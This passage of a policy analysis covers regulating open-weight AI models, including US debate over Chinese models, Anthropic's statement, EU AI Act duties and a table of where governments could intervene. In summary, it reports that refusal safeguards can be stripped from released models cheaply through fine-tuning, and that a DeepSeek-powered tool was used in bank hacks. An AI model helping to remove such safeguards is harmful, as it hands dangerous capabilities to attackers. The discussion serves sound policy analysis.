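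The committees compared this with the spread of cheap network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. A model may be harder to trace than a radio mast, because someone can download, adapt and rename it, then build it into another product. Most of the committees' findings concern hidden use, dependence on China and the copying of American models. Their concern about misuse is that safeguards can be stripped from Zhipu's newest model for "a few thousand dollars in compute", which is still cheap, though somewhat more than the $1,200 that Vonk reported.

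They also cite hacks of several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek sells access to its models as well as publishing them, so the attacker may have used that service rather than a private copy. Either way, a rule about which models American companies may use would not have protected the banks.

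Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same objection to a ban in a statement on 27 July. "Bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses," he wrote for Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supported three other measures:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China
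- stopping industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed

Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to work, so China's government would need to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because preventing their misuse is in China's interest too.

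Anthropic sells access to closed models, so these measures would also hold back some of its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has warned that closer scrutiny of open models could become "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). He means that large companies would use safety rules to keep out smaller ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that Anthropic objects to powerful AI only when the wrong state has it, which is a view about foreign policy rather than safety. That fairly describes the case for chip controls, but it is less fair to the testing proposal, which would apply to Anthropic's own models.

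Amodei was partly answering an industry letter in defence of open weights, which had 77 signatories by 28 July, according to PPC Land. The signatories appealed to a long tradition of building on existing technologies (quoted in Willison, 2026). They argued that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and Amodei largely agreed. He disputed their claims that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

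The balance between attack and defence probably differs by field. In computer security, a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find a flaw and fix it, and Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to investigate a break-in to its own systems. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that reaches everyone within days, so Amodei's argument is stronger there.

The Next Web noted that the signatories' case against restrictions resembled Anthropic's complaint in June about the order on Fable 5: restricting one capable model removes the capability only from people who follow the rules.

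No general ban had followed by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, and people could still download its GLM-5.3 model, so more listings would probably not have kept Chinese weights out of the United States.

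The US government has mostly considered ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November the administration was considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Such a rule could help customers and auditors, but it would not apply to a criminal running an altered model at home.

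### The EU's rule for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, partly exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

Developers lose this exemption if their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

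C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. For the largest Llama 2 this gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³, about a twelfth of the threshold. Kimi K3 has forty times as many weights and may well exceed it, although very large models often use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which lowers the total.

A developer whose model is above the threshold must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. As adopted, the Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

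A voluntary code of practice shows developers how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make their safeguards robust enough for the way they release the model, including against attacks such as fine-tuning. No current way of training a model to refuse meets that standard reliably once the weights are public. The developer of an open-weight model would therefore have to show that the model isn't dangerous even without its refusals, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. Meta declined to sign the code.

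The Act does much less about people who alter models. Under Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the largest Llama 2 model, a third would be more than 500,000 hours of processor time, and Lermen and colleagues removed its safeguards for less than $200. The threshold spares thousands of small businesses from rules they could not follow, but it also means that people who remove safeguards don't have to test the models they publish, though they may be breaking other laws.

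### Where a government could intervene

| Point of control | What it could stop | What it could not do once copies exist | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Publication of a model found to be dangerous, if someone acts on the result | Recall the model | Delay, and expense for small developers |
| Staged or withheld release | Public access while vetted people look for problems | Restore control after publication or a leak | Outsiders wait or never get the weights |
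| Hosting platforms | Easy downloads of altered models | Remove private copies or those on other sites | Researchers and writers lose useful models |
| Companies that run models for others | Misuse on their own servers | Control people with their own hardware | Less privacy and some mistaken refusals |
| Export controls | Some chip sales and access to closed models | Retrieve published weights | Foreign customers lose access, and suppliers lose sales |
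| Liability | Careless releases by companies that courts can reach | Undo harm or find anonymous makers | Fewer releases and higher prices |
| Punishing misuse | Further crimes by offenders who are caught | Prevent the first attack | Very little, unless investigators start monitoring lawful users |

Testing is most useful when somebody has the power to delay a release because of the result. Adam Hadley's more modest proposal is to test, before release, how easily a model's safeguards can be removed, and to publish the results. These tests would be cheap for most developers, but most results would look alike, because nearly every model tested so far has lost its refusals easily. Customers and governments would learn more from tests of what the altered model can do, which cost more and need specialists.

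In a staged release, a developer gives the weights to vetted researchers first and to the public later. NTIA cites estimates that useful research at each stage can take weeks, months or years. If a model is good at hacking, a delay of even a few weeks would let defenders find and fix some flaws. A delay of a year would achieve less if a competitor published a similar model after four months. The weights can also leak during the first stage, as those of the first LLaMA did within days of being given to approved researchers.

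A handful of accounts supply most of the downloads of altered models, so hosting platforms could remove many of these models by acting against those accounts. But the makers could open new accounts or publish elsewhere. The French company Mistral released one of its own models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA describes as designed to avoid control by any one party. Removing altered models from the main sites would therefore mostly deter people who weren't very determined. That could still prevent some harm, if Klempner is right that small obstacles make many would-be attackers give up.

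NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, so companies that run models for others have more control over the largest ones. These companies could check customers, filter requests and refuse to run altered models. But a company that rents out bare servers may not know what its customers run on them. Inspecting every server would remove the privacy that draws many lawful users to open weights, and it would not affect the small models that people run at home.

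Export controls work better on hardware than on files, because American export rules generally don't apply to published software and technology. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the clearest chokepoint. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) describes a November rule that restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

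Chip controls can only slow the training of future models. The United States began restricting chip sales to China in 2022, but the lag between open-weight and closed models has shrunk since then despite the controls. Amodei blames smuggling and distillation for weakening them. The lag might have shrunk faster without the controls, but nobody can observe that directly.

Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm their models cause, which would give them a reason to test carefully. It is harder to decide whether a developer should be liable for a copy that a stranger altered. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against harm from those models and from copies altered at low cost. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Developers of open-weight models had objected, correctly, that they could not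 control what strangers did with the weights, but they do decide whether to publish them. A victim suing a developer would also have to prove which model the offender used, and police have seldom established that publicly.

Punishing misuse restricts other users the least. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. These laws apply equally to users of closed, open-weight and altered models. They are unlikely to deter a hacker in a country that won't extradite, or an attacker who expects to die. Punishment would also come far too late to be the main protection against a biological attack.

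### What lawful users get from open weights

Open weights benefit different users in different ways, though arguments about restrictions tend to treat the benefits as a single item. Researchers need the weights to see how a model works and to test defences. Most of the experiments on safeguard removal would have been impossible without them. NTIA counted safety research by universities, non-profits and individuals among the main benefits, though it noted that such experiments can also reveal new ways to attack closed models.

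A hospital or bank may choose an open-weight model mainly for privacy, because it can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' or customers' records to the developer. A cybersecurity company can keep evidence of an attack private in the same way. These organisations may not need the model's refusals removed, but a developer can't release weights for them to run and adapt privately while preventing others from removing the safeguards.

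Low prices attract many businesses to open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), DoorDash plans to send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models because they are much cheaper, while keeping its most sensitive work with an American provider. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that lower AI costs and other benefits reach many industries (Dille, 2026). Software companies and their customers both have an interest in cheap models.

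Open weights also allow more competition, since several companies can host the same model and customers can switch between them. The House committees warn that this may not last. Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A business that already has a copy can usually keep running it, but may have to pay for the next version or do without it.

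For other countries, national independence is probably the strongest reason to want open weights. The June order on Fable 5 was directed at foreign nationals, and a foreign hospital that relied on the model would have lost it overnight, while a hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model would have been unaffected. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, connects the debate over a ban with this question of "digital sovereignty". Open weights give only partial independence, because a country that can't train its own models still depends on others to publish better ones. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

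### Would restrictions hand the field to China?

Supporters of American open models argue that restricting them would leave the rest of the world to use Chinese ones. The House committees found that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want, and their first group of recommendations is about building one.

The US government chose not to restrict open weights in 2024 and has officially encouraged them since 2025, so American restrictions don't explain why Chinese models came to dominate. Leading American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have chosen to keep their best models closed. Heavy new obligations on the remaining American publishers could widen the gap, but a 30-day test would be unlikely to make much difference to a model already months behind.

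A better American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China, and customers might find it easier to trust. It would not reduce criminal misuse, because an American model with its safeguards removed is as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one of the same ability. A rule that applied only to American developers would currently prevent little misuse, because criminals could download a better Chinese model instead. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, was about twelve weeks further behind the closed frontier than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The rule would matter much more if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of anything already available. That release could meet NTIA's third condition, and the government would have to decide before the weights were public.
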